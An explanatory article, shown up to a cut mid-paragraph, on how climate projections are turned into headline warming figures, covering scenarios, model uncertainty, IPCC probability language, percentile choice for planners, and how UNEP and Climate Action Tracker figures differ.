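# How climate projections become headline numbers, and what that does to public trust

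## What a climate projection is and where its range comes from

A climate projection describes how the climate would change if greenhouse gas emissions followed a specified path. Scientists make projections by running computer models of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. They report the results as ranges with probabilities because the models differ and the climate also fluctuates on its own. The public mostly sees a single figure from the range, such as the degrees of warming by 2100, the centimetres of sea-level rise, or the year in which the Arctic will lose its summer ice.

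The best-known projections come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. It published its Sixth Assessment Report between 2021 and 2023. The volume on physical science came out in August 2021 and opens with the *Summary for Policymakers*, which Allan, Arias and colleagues drafted.

Unlike a prediction, or forecast, a projection is an estimate of what would happen if certain assumptions held. For example, a bank's savings calculator can project how much an account would hold in 2050 if the customer paid in £200 a month. The result may be a range, since interest rates may change. To predict what the account will hold, the bank would also have to judge how much the customer will really pay in. If the customer stops paying in 2030 and ends up with less than the bank predicted, the prediction was wrong, but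 the projection hasn't been tested, because it assumed that the payments would continue.

*Communicating climate futures* (Painter, Marshall and Leitzell, 2024), a study of how news sites reported the IPCC's work, quotes the climate scientist Michael MacCracken on the difference between a prediction and a projection. For a decision maker, he wrote, a prediction concerns an event that is likely to occur "no matter what they do". A projection has the form "if this, then that", and usually concerns something the decision maker can influence. Climate modellers draw the line slightly differently. They usually keep "prediction" for model runs that also start from the observed state of the climate, as a weather forecast does, according to *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2021 volume.

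### From emissions to warming

Every projection begins with an emissions scenario, an internally consistent account of what the world might emit. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment used five in 2021. A label such as SSP2-4.5 combines a storyline about society (the second "Shared Socioeconomic Pathway") with the approximate extra heating in 2100, here 4.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The uncertainty at this step is about what people will do, and the IPCC gave none of the five scenarios a probability. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the scenarios for the next generation of models, described in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They assign no probabilities either, but they judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the highest of the IPCC's five and the successor to RCP8.5, have become implausible.

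Modellers then have to convert emissions into concentrations. Allan and colleagues report that over the past six decades land and ocean have taken up about 56% of the carbon dioxide that people emitted each year. The rest stayed in the air and raised the concentration to 410 parts per million in 2019, 47% above the 1750 level. Nobody knows exactly how well forests, soils and seawater will keep absorbing carbon as they warm, and the effect on concentrations could be large. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather notes in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* that if carbon-cycle feedbacks are at the high end of published estimates, the emissions of RCP4.5, a middling scenario from an older set, would produce the carbon dioxide concentrations of RCP6.0, the next one up. The model runs behind the Sixth Assessment's scenarios mostly left out this uncertainty, because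 modellers fed them concentrations directly. Van Vuuren and colleagues want most runs in the next round to start from emissions, so that the results reflect uncertainty about the carbon cycle.

Higher greenhouse gas concentrations slow the escape of heat to space. Scientists call the resulting change in the planet's energy balance radiative forcing. The IPCC estimated the forcing from human influence since 1750 at 2.72 watts per square metre in 2019, with a 90% range of 1.96 to 3.48. Much of the uncertainty comes from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, which cool the planet and offset part of the greenhouse effect. Observations constrain their past influence less well than that of greenhouse gases. As the surface warms, it sends more heat back to space, so the remaining imbalance is smaller than the forcing. The imbalance averaged 0.79 watts per square metre between 2006 and 2018,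 and 91% of that heat went into the ocean.

How much the planet warms from a given increase in greenhouse gases depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Doubling the 1750 level of about 278 parts per million would bring it to about 556. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that a doubling would warm the planet by 5°C to 6°C. The IPCC now gives a best estimate of 3°C. It considers a value between 2.5°C and 4°C likely (at least a 66% chance) and one between 2°C and 5°C very likely (at least 90%). Its previous assessment, in 2013, gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and no best estimate. The IPCC narrowed the range by combining evidence from the physics of processes such as cloud formation, the thermometer record, the climates of the distant past, and relationships across models between climate sensitivity and things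 scientists can observe.

That definition covers eventual warming, which takes hundreds to thousands of years to arrive in full because the deep ocean warms slowly. Warming in 2100 therefore depends more closely on a second measure, the transient climate response, which is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise. The IPCC's likely range for it is 1.4°C to 2.2°C.

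### Three sources of spread

The uncertainties along this chain fall under two headings, emissions and the climate's response to them, with the carbon cycle belonging to the response. Natural variability makes a third. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked out how much each contributes at different distances into the future. (They call their figures predictions, but every one assumes an emissions path.)

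They took runs of 15 climate models under three emissions scenarios, 45 runs in all, and fitted a smooth curve to each. The wiggles around the curves gave them natural variability, V. The spread between models within a scenario, averaged over the three scenarios, gave them model uncertainty, M. In calculating it they gave less weight to models that had warmed too much or too little by the year 2000. The spread between the average curves of the three scenarios gave them scenario uncertainty, S. They assumed that the three do not interact, which let them add the variances:

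total variance = V + M + S

In the first decade, natural variability makes up 40% to 60% of the total uncertainty in most regions, and disagreement between models makes up nearly all the rest. The choice of scenario makes little difference for about 30 years because emissions affect temperature with a delay. By the fourth decade, model disagreement is the largest source of uncertainty almost everywhere. In the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty dominates over much of the globe, although model disagreement is still larger near the poles. Natural variability is by then a minor part of the total because the other two sources have grown, while Hawkins and Sutton treat it as constant.

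The Sixth Assessment's figures have the same pattern. For 2021–2040, the best estimates of warming under all five scenarios lie between 1.5°C and 1.6°C, while the range within any one scenario is 0.5°C or 0.6°C wide. For 2081–2100, the best estimates run from 1.4°C to 4.4°C.

Natural variability accounts for only a small share of the range in 2100, but it governs what people see from one year to the next. Global temperature in a single year can sit about 0.25°C above or below the long-term trend. The IPCC illustrates the effect over longer periods with 100 runs of one model that have the same emissions and differ only in their internal weather. From 2011 to 2021, some of the runs warmed and some cooled, although all of them warm in the long term. A decade of slow or fast warming is therefore weak evidence that a projection for 2100 is too high or too low. The effect lasts longer in smaller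 regions. In two runs of one model under the same scenario, the averages for northern South America in 2081–2100 differed by 1°C because of chance fluctuations alone.

The shares that Hawkins and Sutton found depend on the scenarios and methods they used. Leaving out a very high scenario would shrink S. Including carbon-cycle feedbacks, which they omitted, would enlarge the response part at long horizons. They regard each of their estimates as a lower limit. Their method also measures how far models differ from one another, which need not equal how far the models are from the truth. The broad result is more robust than the percentages, as they saw no reason to expect that better methods would change it for the next few decades.

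The three sources also differ in how they can be reduced. Research can in principle narrow the uncertainty in the climate's response, but it can do little about natural variability beyond a few years ahead. The spread between scenarios will close only as societies choose what to emit.

### Ensembles and the "hot model" problem

An ensemble is a set of model runs whose spread is used to describe uncertainty. Some ensembles repeat one model from slightly different starting conditions, which isolates natural variability, and others vary the settings inside one model. The ensembles behind most headline projections combine many models from different institutes. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects their runs. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 84 models from at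 least 43 institutes are available through CMIP.

Such a collection holds whatever models the institutes were able to contribute, which Katzenberger and colleagues call an "ensemble of opportunity". Because nobody drew the models at random from all the models that might be right, 30 out of 40 warming by more than 3°C does not imply a 75% chance of more than 3°C. Some newer groups run adapted versions of an existing model, so the same idea about clouds can be counted several times, and averaging doesn't remove an error that many models share. The raw spread can be too narrow, since no model fully represents slow processes and tipping points, but it can also be too wide.

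The range of climate sensitivity in CMIP6, the generation of models used in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, extended too high, a problem known as "hot models". Sensitivity exceeded 5°C in 18% of the new models, and 27% were more sensitive than any model of the previous generation, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest article by climate researchers. The IPCC traced the higher values to clouds, whose amplifying effect on warming was about 20% larger than in the earlier models. Studies found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also had trouble simulating it.

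Earlier IPCC assessments mostly treated every model as equally good and reported the average and the spread. For the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC averaged the results of three studies that weighted models by their agreement with the observed temperature record. It then combined these with results from an emulator, a simple and fast climate model, tuned to the IPCC's own range for climate sensitivity. The resulting "assessed warming" for 2100 was 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the raw average of the models, depending on the scenario.

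None of this means that climate models in general exaggerate. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, warned that people would easily misconstrue the claim that the new ensemble "runs hot", and argued against generalising about the models as a group. Over most of the historical period, the ensemble's average was within 0.2°C of the observed temperature change. The researchers writing for Carbon Brief would keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, since a sensitivity above 5°C remains possible. They object that the ensemble has too many such models, which pull up the average.

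The IPCC could apply this correction to global temperature, ocean warming and sea level, but had no equally robust method for other quantities. Researchers who study rainfall, heatwaves or harvests in one country still work from the raw models, and those who weight all the models equally may publish more severe impacts than the IPCC's own warming figures would support. The Carbon Brief article describes two ways to avoid this. Researchers can drop models whose transient response lies outside the likely range, which removes about 40% of the ensemble. Or they can report each model's results at a set level of warming, such as 2°C, which keeps every model but doesn't show when that warming will be reached.

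### The assessed ranges

The table gives the IPCC's assessed warming for 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900.

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emissions | Best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | very low: net zero around 2050, then below zero | 1.4°C | 1.0°C to 1.8°C |
| SSP1-2.6 | low: net zero after 2050, then below zero | 1.8°C | 1.3°C to 2.4°C |
| SSP2-4.5 | intermediate: near current levels until mid-century | 2.7°C | 2.1°C to 3.5°C |
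| SSP3-7.0 | high: roughly double by 2100 | 3.6°C | 2.8°C to 4.6°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | very high: roughly double by 2050 | 4.4°C | 3.3°C to 5.7°C |

The ranges overlap, even for some paths that are not neighbours. If the climate proves very sensitive, the intermediate path could end the century with 3.5°C of warming, more than the 3.3°C possible on the very high path if the climate proves insensitive. The ranges also widen as emissions rise, from a width of 0.8°C under SSP1-1.9 to 2.4°C under SSP5-8.5, because uncertainty about the climate's response applies to a larger warming influence.

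Each row holds emissions fixed, so the range has to be wider when emissions can vary too. Hausfather reviewed studies of warming under policies already in force. Their central estimates for 2100 have a median of 2.7°C and mostly fall between 2.3°C and 3°C. Including uncertainty about both emissions and the climate's response widens the typical range to 1.9°C–3.7°C.

### Calibrated language, and one sentence read in full

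"Very likely" at the head of the last column is a technical term. The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for probability, its calibrated language, and prints the terms in italics. Allan and colleagues list these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% |
| extremely likely | 95–100% |
| very likely | 90–100% |
| likely | 66–100% |
| more likely than not | more than 50% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% |
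| unlikely | 0–33% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% |
| extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms overlap, so something with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, though readers may attach a different figure to the word. Square brackets after a number mark a very likely range, or 90% interval, as in 1.09 [0.95 to 1.20] °C for the warming observed by 2011–2020.

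Confidence is a separate scale with five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rates the evidence behind a finding and how well that evidence agrees, and it has no percentages. A single statement can use both scales. For example, the IPCC gives climate sensitivity a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper limit.

These terms are enough to interpret a typical IPCC sentence, slightly shortened here: under SSP2-4.5, global surface temperature averaged over 2081–2100 is very likely to be 2.1°C to 3.5°C higher than in 1850–1900.

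The warming figure is an average over the whole surface of the planet. Land warms faster than the ocean, likely by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, so most people would live with more warming than the average. The baseline is 1850–1900, the earliest period with enough measurements around the world, and it is used to approximate the pre-industrial climate. About 0.85°C of the warming had already happened by 1995–2014. One newspaper could therefore correctly report 2.7°C of warming since 1850–1900, while another correctly reported about 1.85°C since 1995–2014.

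The figure given for 2100 is a 20-year average centred on about 2090. Averaging smooths out most natural variability, but under a scenario in which temperatures are still rising, 2100 itself would be somewhat warmer than the figure. The IPCC also uses a 20-year average to judge whether global warming has reached 1.5°C, so one year above that level does not mean that warming has reached it.

The sentence omits the best estimate, 2.7°C, which appears in the table. This is slightly below the range's midpoint of 2.8°C because the range extends further above the best estimate than below it. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, so there is up to a 10% chance that the true figure falls above or below the range.

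That probability applies only to a world that follows SSP2-4.5. The IPCC attaches no probability to the scenario, so nobody can work out from the sentence how likely the world is to warm by 2.1°C to 3.5°C. The table's full range, from 1.0°C to 5.7°C, has no probability either. It is a scenario envelope, which runs from the lowest figure for the lowest-emissions scenario to the highest figure for the highest-emissions scenario.

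## How one distribution yields many defensible single numbers

Under a single emissions scenario, a projection is a probability distribution of warming, and a headline number is one point on it. *On the death of RCP8.5*, a May 2026 article by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, gives such a distribution for the newest set's medium scenario, in which current policies continue. They ran the FaIR emulator 841 times, varying the settings for climate sensitivity and the carbon cycle. The median warming in 2100 was 2.8°C, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 2.1°C and 3.7°C. About 2% of the runs reached 4°C or more.

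That calculation used placeholder emissions. The final scenario came out in September 2026, and *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives it a median warming of 2.9°C, a range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C and about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C. With the final figures, every number derived from the May distribution would rise by 0.1°C or 0.2°C.

### Seven summaries of one curve

A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the warming follows a bell curve, fits the May figures closely. It needs only a median, 2.8°C, and a spread on the logarithmic scale, 0.172. Any percentile then follows from a short formula:

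warming = 2.8 × exp(0.172 × z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the centre of a bell curve and the percentile in question (0 for the 50th, 1.645 for the 95th and −1.645 for the 5th). The formula gives 2.1°C for the 5th percentile, 3.7°C for the 95th, and a 1.9% chance of exceeding 4°C. The curve is a convenient way to fill in values between those that Hausfather and colleagues published, and no physical law requires this shape.

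| Summary | Meaning | Warming in 2100 | Chance of more warming than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | the peak of the curve, where outcomes are most densely packed | 2.7°C | 57% |
| Median | the middle outcome | 2.8°C | 50% |
| Mean | the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability | 2.84°C | 47% |
| 66th percentile | about two outcomes in three lie below it | 3.0°C | 34% |
| 80th percentile | four in five lie below it | 3.2°C | 20% |
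| 90th percentile | nine in ten lie below it | 3.5°C | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 19 in 20 lie below it | 3.7°C | 5% |

The mode, median and mean differ because the curve has a longer tail on the warm side, which pulls the mean up. For a lognormal curve, the mode is the median multiplied by exp(−0.172²), and the mean is the median multiplied by exp(0.172²/2). The differences are small because the curve is only slightly asymmetrical. If the spread were twice as large, the median would stay at 2.8°C, but the mode would fall to 2.5°C and the mean would rise to 3.0°C.

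Each number in the table describes the distribution correctly, although the highest is a degree above the lowest. One writer could report "3.5°C by 2100" and another "2.7°C by 2100" from the same 841 model runs.

### Why a single number needs a stated purpose

Statisticians call a single-valued forecast a point forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that a request for one is incomplete unless the person asking either names the summary they want, such as the mean or a particular percentile, or says in advance how they will penalise errors. Without either, a forecaster has no basis for choosing between 2.7°C and 3.5°C, and nobody can judge afterwards whether the choice was good.

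A rule for penalising errors is a loss function, or scoring function. It assigns a cost to each combination of forecast and outcome. The best point forecast is the number with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the whole distribution, and different loss functions lead to different summaries:

- If the cost is the square of the error, the best number is the mean. The expected squared error of any number equals the variance of the distribution plus the squared distance between that number and the mean, so it is smallest when that distance is zero.
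- If the cost is simply the size of the error, the best number is the median.
- If every miss outside a very narrow window costs the same, however large it is, the best number lies close to the mode.

Small changes to the rule can change the best answer. Suppose a judge measures each error as a percentage of the actual warming. An error of half a degree then counts for more if the world warms by 2°C than if it warms by 4°C, so the forecaster does better by aiming lower. For the May distribution, the best answer under this rule is 2.7°C instead of 2.8°C.

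It's hard to reward a forecaster for reporting the mode, even though it seems the natural reading of "the most likely warming". Statisticians call a summary elicitable if some scoring function makes the honest answer the unique best one. Means and percentiles generally have this property, but the mode does not, according to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017). A scorer could instead check whether forecasts come within, say, 0.1°C of the actual warming, but the best answer would then depend partly on the margin chosen.

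Nobody will be able to score a projection for 2100 for decades, and even then only if emissions have followed the assumed path. The argument still applies to choosing a number today, because people use these numbers to make decisions, and wrong decisions cause losses. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) leaves the decision maker to determine which summary is needed, or which loss function best captures the losses from an inaccurate forecast. Climate scientists can supply the distribution, but they don't know how much each user would lose from an error.

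The right number depends on what it is used for. Suppose an economist is estimating climate damage, and damage grows with the square of warming. Hot outcomes then raise the average damage more than cool ones lower it, so the average is higher than the damage at the median warming of 2.8°C. The single temperature that reproduces the average damage is about 2.9°C, which is not the mode, median or mean of the distribution.

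### The best number for a planner

For someone preparing for climate change, warming that exceeds expectations often costs more than warming that falls short of them. Suppose that a city is building drains and cooling systems to last until 2100 and has to choose a level of global warming, a, to design them for. Let T be the warming that occurs. If T is above a, the city has prepared for too little and pays c_u for every degree of the shortfall, in damage and repairs. If T is below a, it has prepared for too much and has wasted c_o for every degree of the excess. Its expected cost is

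L(a) = c_u × E[max(T − a, 0)] + c_o × E[max(a − T, 0)]

where E stands for the average over the distribution.

Now let the city raise its design level very slightly. Write F(a) for the probability that warming stays at or below a. With probability 1 − F(a), warming exceeds the design level, and the extra preparation saves money at the rate c_u. With probability F(a), the extra preparation was unnecessary and wastes money at the rate c_o. The expected cost therefore changes at the rate

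L′(a) = c_o × F(a) − c_u × (1 − F(a))

At low design levels this rate is negative, so it pays to prepare for more. The cost reaches its minimum where the rate is zero, which gives

F(a) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The best single number for the city is thus the value at the percentile c_u / (c_u + c_o). If errors in both directions cost the same, the city should prepare for the median. If preparing for too little costs four times as much per degree as preparing for too much, the city should use the 80th percentile, 3.2°C. If it costs nine times as much, the city should use the 90th percentile, 3.5°C.

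The rule can also give a number below the median. A company that can cheaply add cooling equipment later loses little by installing too little now. If preparing for too much costs the company four times as much as preparing for too little, it should plan for the 20th percentile, which is 2.4°C.

Choosing the wrong percentile can be expensive. If the city with the nine-to-one ratio builds for the median, its expected cost is about 2.1 units, where one unit is what it wastes by preparing for one degree too much. Building for 3.5°C lowers the expected cost to about 0.95 units, even though there is a 90% chance that the city will have prepared for more warming than it gets.

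This derivation assumes that costs rise in proportion to the error and that the city decides only once. If damage grows faster than the shortfall, the best number is higher. If the city can raise its defences as evidence comes in, it can start with a lower number.

The formula also takes the distribution as given, and this one holds only if current policies continue. In his earlier review of current-policy studies, Hausfather cites a survey of IPCC authors in which 58% expected at least an even chance of 3°C or more by 2100. On the May curve that chance is 34%. The survey asked what respondents expected for the world as a whole, so they could allow for weaker policies as well as a more sensitive climate. A planner who shares their view would need a warmer distribution before applying the formula, and one who expects stronger policies would need a cooler one.

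### When a planning number becomes an expectation

Reporting a planning number without its purpose misleads readers. Suppose the city publishes its design level, and a newspaper reports that the world "is expected to warm by 3.5°C". The newspaper has presented a warming level with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded as the central estimate, overstating the median by 0.7°C.

Other decision makers may then rely on the report. A farmer who would lose as much by overestimating warming as by underestimating it by the same amount should plan for 2.8°C. Planning for 3.5°C instead would raise the farmer's expected cost by about 80%.

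A second city, with the same nine-to-one ratio as the first, may make the opposite error and count the safety margin twice. If its engineers mistake 3.5°C for the median and add the usual safety margin, they get about 4.4°C. They believe the chance of exceeding this level is 1 in 10, but on the original distribution it is about 1 in 200. The same thing can happen along a chain of government agencies if each adds a margin to the figure it receives. This is one reason for a government that sets a national planning temperature to state its percentile.

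The confusion also distorts any later check of the projection. The first city chose the 3.5°C figure because warming would probably stay below it. If emissions follow the medium scenario and the world warms by 2.8°C, a critic could still cite 3.5°C as a failed forecast that was too high by a quarter.

Readers can't tell from the number alone what went wrong, because different combinations of scenario, year and percentile can produce the same figure. In the May calculations, 3.7°C is the 95th percentile of warming in 2100 under the medium scenario, and also roughly the central estimate for 2150. The central estimate for 2100 under the high scenario, in which governments roll back current policies, is 3.3°C, which is also close to the 83rd percentile under the medium one. A reader who sees "3.3°C" can't tell whether the writer is assuming higher emissions or a more sensitive climate.

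### Two published figures for current policies

Two organisations publish widely quoted annual estimates of warming under current policies, and they have used different percentiles. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, quotes the median. Its latest estimate is 2.7°C in 2100, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C (*Warming Projections Global Update*, 2026).

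The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) quotes a higher point on the distribution in its annual *Emissions Gap Report*. Its 2025 figure was 2.8°C, and warming has a 66% chance of staying below that level throughout the century, according to *UNEP*, a Carbon Brief article (Tandon and Keating, 2025). By the planner's formula, this figure would suit someone for whom preparing for too little warming costs about twice as much as preparing for too much. UNEP regards a chance above 66% as "likely", in line with the IPCC's calibrated language, and doesn't justify its figure by comparing those costs.

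Readers can easily miss this basis. The opening summary of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gives 2.8°C without a percentile, and the 66% chance appears only in a later bullet point. The abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also omits the percentile. The Independent's *World on track for 2.8C warming under current policies, says UN* called the figure the "predicted global temperature rise". A reader would naturally take that to mean the expected rise, but a figure with a 66% chance of not being exceeded is somewhat above the middle of the distribution.

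The gap between the 66th percentile and the median can be estimated from the 2024 edition. UNEP's headline figure that year was 3.1°C, while Carbon Brief's *New climate pledges need ‘quantum leap’ in ambition to deliver Paris goals* reported the same edition's result for a 50% chance, 2.9°C. Both figures used the same emissions and models, so the 0.2°C difference came entirely from the percentile. The lognormal curve gives the same gap, since its 66th percentile is 7.4% above its median and 2.9°C plus 7.4% is 3.1°C.

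The same conversion turns the 2025 figure of 2.8°C into a median of about 2.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's median at the time was also 2.6°C. Essentially all of the 0.2°C difference between the two organisations' headline figures came from reporting different percentiles.

The 2026 edition again gives 2.8°C for current policies. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) introduced the figure without a percentile. The edition's executive summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprinted, still uses a 66% chance when it gives the peak warming of its low-emission scenarios. If the current-policy figure has kept that basis as well, the comparison looks like this:

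| Estimate for current policies | Published figure | Chance of staying at or below it | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 66% | 2.9°C (published) |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 66% | 2.6°C (converted) |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2025 | 2.6°C | 50% | 2.6°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 66%, if unchanged | 2.6°C (converted) |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C | 50% | 2.7°C |

On this reading, the published figures for 2026 differ by only 0.1°C because UNEP's higher percentile adds about 0.2°C and its lower median subtracts about 0.1°C. If UNEP had switched to a median in 2026, the whole 0.1°C would come from emissions assumptions and modelling rather than the percentile.

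The difference between the medians may reflect little more than timing. Climate Action Tracker notes that the 2026 *Emissions Gap Report* uses its data from 2025, when its own estimate was still 2.6°C. It attributes the rise to 2.7°C mostly to updated historical data and refined projections of existing policies, rather than major new policy developments. Because every figure is rounded to the nearest tenth of a degree, the true difference between the medians could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2°C.

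UNEP's number also refers to the highest warming during the century, while Climate Action Tracker's refers to warming in 2100. Under current policies this makes practically no difference, because temperatures are still rising in 2100.

Mixing percentiles can also distort a trend. Someone who followed UNEP's reports through Carbon Brief would have read 2.9°C in 2024 and 2.8°C in 2025, an apparent fall of 0.1°C. But the 2024 article used a 50% chance and the 2025 article a 66% chance. Using a 66% chance for both years, the fall was 0.3°C, from 3.1°C to 2.8°C. UNEP attributes about a third of that fall to changes in method, so even 0.3°C overstates what governments achieved.

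The number 2.8°C now has two meanings. For Hausfather and colleagues it is the median of the illustrative medium scenario, and for UNEP in 2025 it was the value with a 66% chance of not being exceeded. Although the headline number is the same, the Hausfather projection is 0.2°C higher on either measure: the medians are 2.8°C and 2.6°C, and the 66% values are 3.0°C and 2.8°C. The reverse happened in 2025, when UNEP and Climate Action Tracker reported different headline numbers even though their underlying projections agreed.

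## Emissions scenarios without probabilities, and how the highest came to be called business as usual

UNEP and Climate Action Tracker assume that governments keep their current policies. Their percentiles describe how the climate might respond to the resulting emissions, not how likely governments are to keep those policies until 2100. The researchers who write emissions scenarios have declined to estimate likelihoods of that kind for more than 25 years.

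The practice of presenting emissions scenarios without probabilities goes back to the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), published in 2000. SRES used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios, which differed in population, wealth, technology and cooperation between countries. None included climate policies. SRES named no scenario as the most likely, or even as the central one, and offered the full set as the best description of the uncertainty.

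### An envelope from 1.4°C to 5.8°C

For its 2001 assessment, the IPCC had to turn these scenarios into temperatures. Its scientists tuned a simple climate model to seven complex ones, whose climate sensitivities ran from 1.7°C to 4.2°C, and applied it to 35 of the scenarios. The lowest result was 1.4°C of warming between 1990 and 2100, and the highest was 5.8°C. The IPCC published that span as its range for the century. (Measured from 1850–1900, both figures would be higher.)

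The range of 1.4°C to 5.8°C covers the results of all the scenarios, and its ends are much less likely than its middle. Warming would reach 5.8°C only if emissions followed one of the highest paths and the climate was about as sensitive as the most sensitive model. If one scenario in 35 is high enough, and the climate has a one-in-20 chance of being sensitive enough, the chance of both is 1 in 700. The true figure would be larger because other combinations could also produce 5.8°C, but a reader who saw only "1.4°C to 5.8°C" could not tell that the top was a remote possibility.

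The width of a projected range also depends on which scenarios people happen to write. The IPCC's previous range, from 1995, was 0.8°C to 3.5°C, and the top had since risen by 2.3°C. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, attribute much of the increase to the new scenarios, especially their lower emissions of sulphur dioxide, which forms cooling particles, and the rest to improved modelling, including of the carbon cycle. The IPCC did not estimate in either report how likely such extreme warming was.

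The 2001 envelope was too narrow in one respect, because it left out uncertainty about how strongly warming would weaken the natural uptake of carbon. The scenarios gave carbon dioxide concentrations of 540 to 970 parts per million in 2100, but the IPCC's own range was 490 to 1,260 with that uncertainty included.

### The dispute over odds

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had argued during the drafting that the IPCC should attach probabilities to its scenarios. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Schneider (2001) wrote that combating global warming required first assessing how likely it was. Schneider (2006) explained his reasoning more fully in a later essay, *Climate Change*. Risk is probability multiplied by consequence, so a politician who must weigh warming against housing, security and clean water needs both. A 10-kilometre asteroid would be a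 worse catastrophe than climate change, but governments don't organise themselves around preventing one, because they know the odds are about one in 100 million a year. If scientists refuse to estimate the odds of emissions scenarios, politicians will have to guess what the scientists think.

Schneider accepted that such odds would be subjective, but he thought low-confidence estimates from people who had studied the question were better than guesses from people who had not.

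Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped to write SRES, replied in *Nature* two months later with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that scientists should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Schneider summarised his opponents' view as being that a social future is unknowable. Emissions in 2100 depend on choices that people have not yet made and may make partly in response to the projections.

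*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) develops the case for leaving probabilities off emissions scenarios. It does not object to probabilities for physical quantities such as climate sensitivity, which scientists can estimate by comparing models with past temperatures. Population, technology and politics are harder to assign probabilities to, because each affects the others and the relationships between them change. Probabilities derived from the 19th century would have been a poor guide to the 20th. The paper calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to feed into a model of it, or how to rank the results.

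Lempert and colleagues also expected published probabilities to do harm, because decision makers tend to treat any distribution as a true measure of what will happen and to find it most credible when it fits their existing priorities. Lempert's group would start from the decision instead. An analyst tests a proposed plan in thousands of possible futures, picks out those in which it fails, and looks for cheap ways to protect against them. A city choosing the size of its drains would look for a design that works acceptably under every scenario, and would need odds only for the few futures in which the design still failed. The group concedes that this method is subjective too, since someone has to choose which futures to test.

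### Wigley and Raper put numbers on the range

Wigley and Raper did the calculation Schneider had asked for, and *Science* published it in July 2001. They treated five things as uncertain: emissions, climate sensitivity, the carbon cycle, the effect of aerosols, and the mixing of heat into the ocean. They divided the distribution for climate sensitivity into 25 equally probable slices, and those for the carbon cycle, aerosols, and ocean mixing into five each. They then ran every combination under all 35 scenarios, 109,375 runs in total, and gave each scenario the same weight.

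The median warming between 1990 and 2100 was 3.1°C, and the 90% interval was 1.7°C to 4.9°C. The chance of less than 1.4°C was 1.7%, and the chance of more than 5.8°C was 0.6%. On these assumptions, the IPCC's range of 1.4°C to 5.8°C covered almost 98% of the probability, which was spread very unevenly across the range.

Some of the assumptions had little effect on the result. In a simpler version of the calculation, Wigley and Raper replaced their curve for climate sensitivity with a flat one, in which every value between two limits is equally likely, and the 95th percentile of warming moved by about 0.2°C. Equal weights for the scenarios were harder to defend, and the IPCC (2007) called them the study's most controversial assumption. They make the answer depend on which scenarios are on the list, even though they seem neutral. If a modelling team had contributed five more coal-heavy scenarios,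 the calculated chance of extreme warming would have gone up without any new evidence.

Wigley and Raper agreed that the assumption needed more work. For example, some of the high scenarios implied severe ozone pollution, which governments would probably act against to protect public health. Such action alone could lower the heating in those scenarios by up to 1 watt per square metre.

In a press release from their employer, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR 2001), Wigley said that planning is difficult if people believe all scenarios are equally likely. He had just weighted the scenarios equally himself, but this did not make all temperatures equally likely, because many combinations of emissions and climate sensitivity lead to about 3°C of warming and very few lead to 5.8°C.

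The newspaper coverage gave some support to the fear that probabilities would mislead. The Independent ran the headline *Catastrophic climate change '90% certain'*. Wigley and Raper had given a 90% chance that warming would fall between 1.7°C and 4.9°C, assuming no climate policy. The headline applied the 90% to catastrophe, implying that warming anywhere in that range, even 1.7°C, would be catastrophic.

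### Can experts give odds, and do users invent them?

Whether future emissions can be given usable probabilities is partly an empirical question. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) divided the possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and asked people who develop or use scenarios to compare them two at a time. For each of the 15 pairs, participants moved a slider to show how much likelier one range was than the other. Ho and colleagues then found the probability distribution that best fitted each person's answers. They analysed 66 sets of answers about a baseline in which climate policy would be mild at best.

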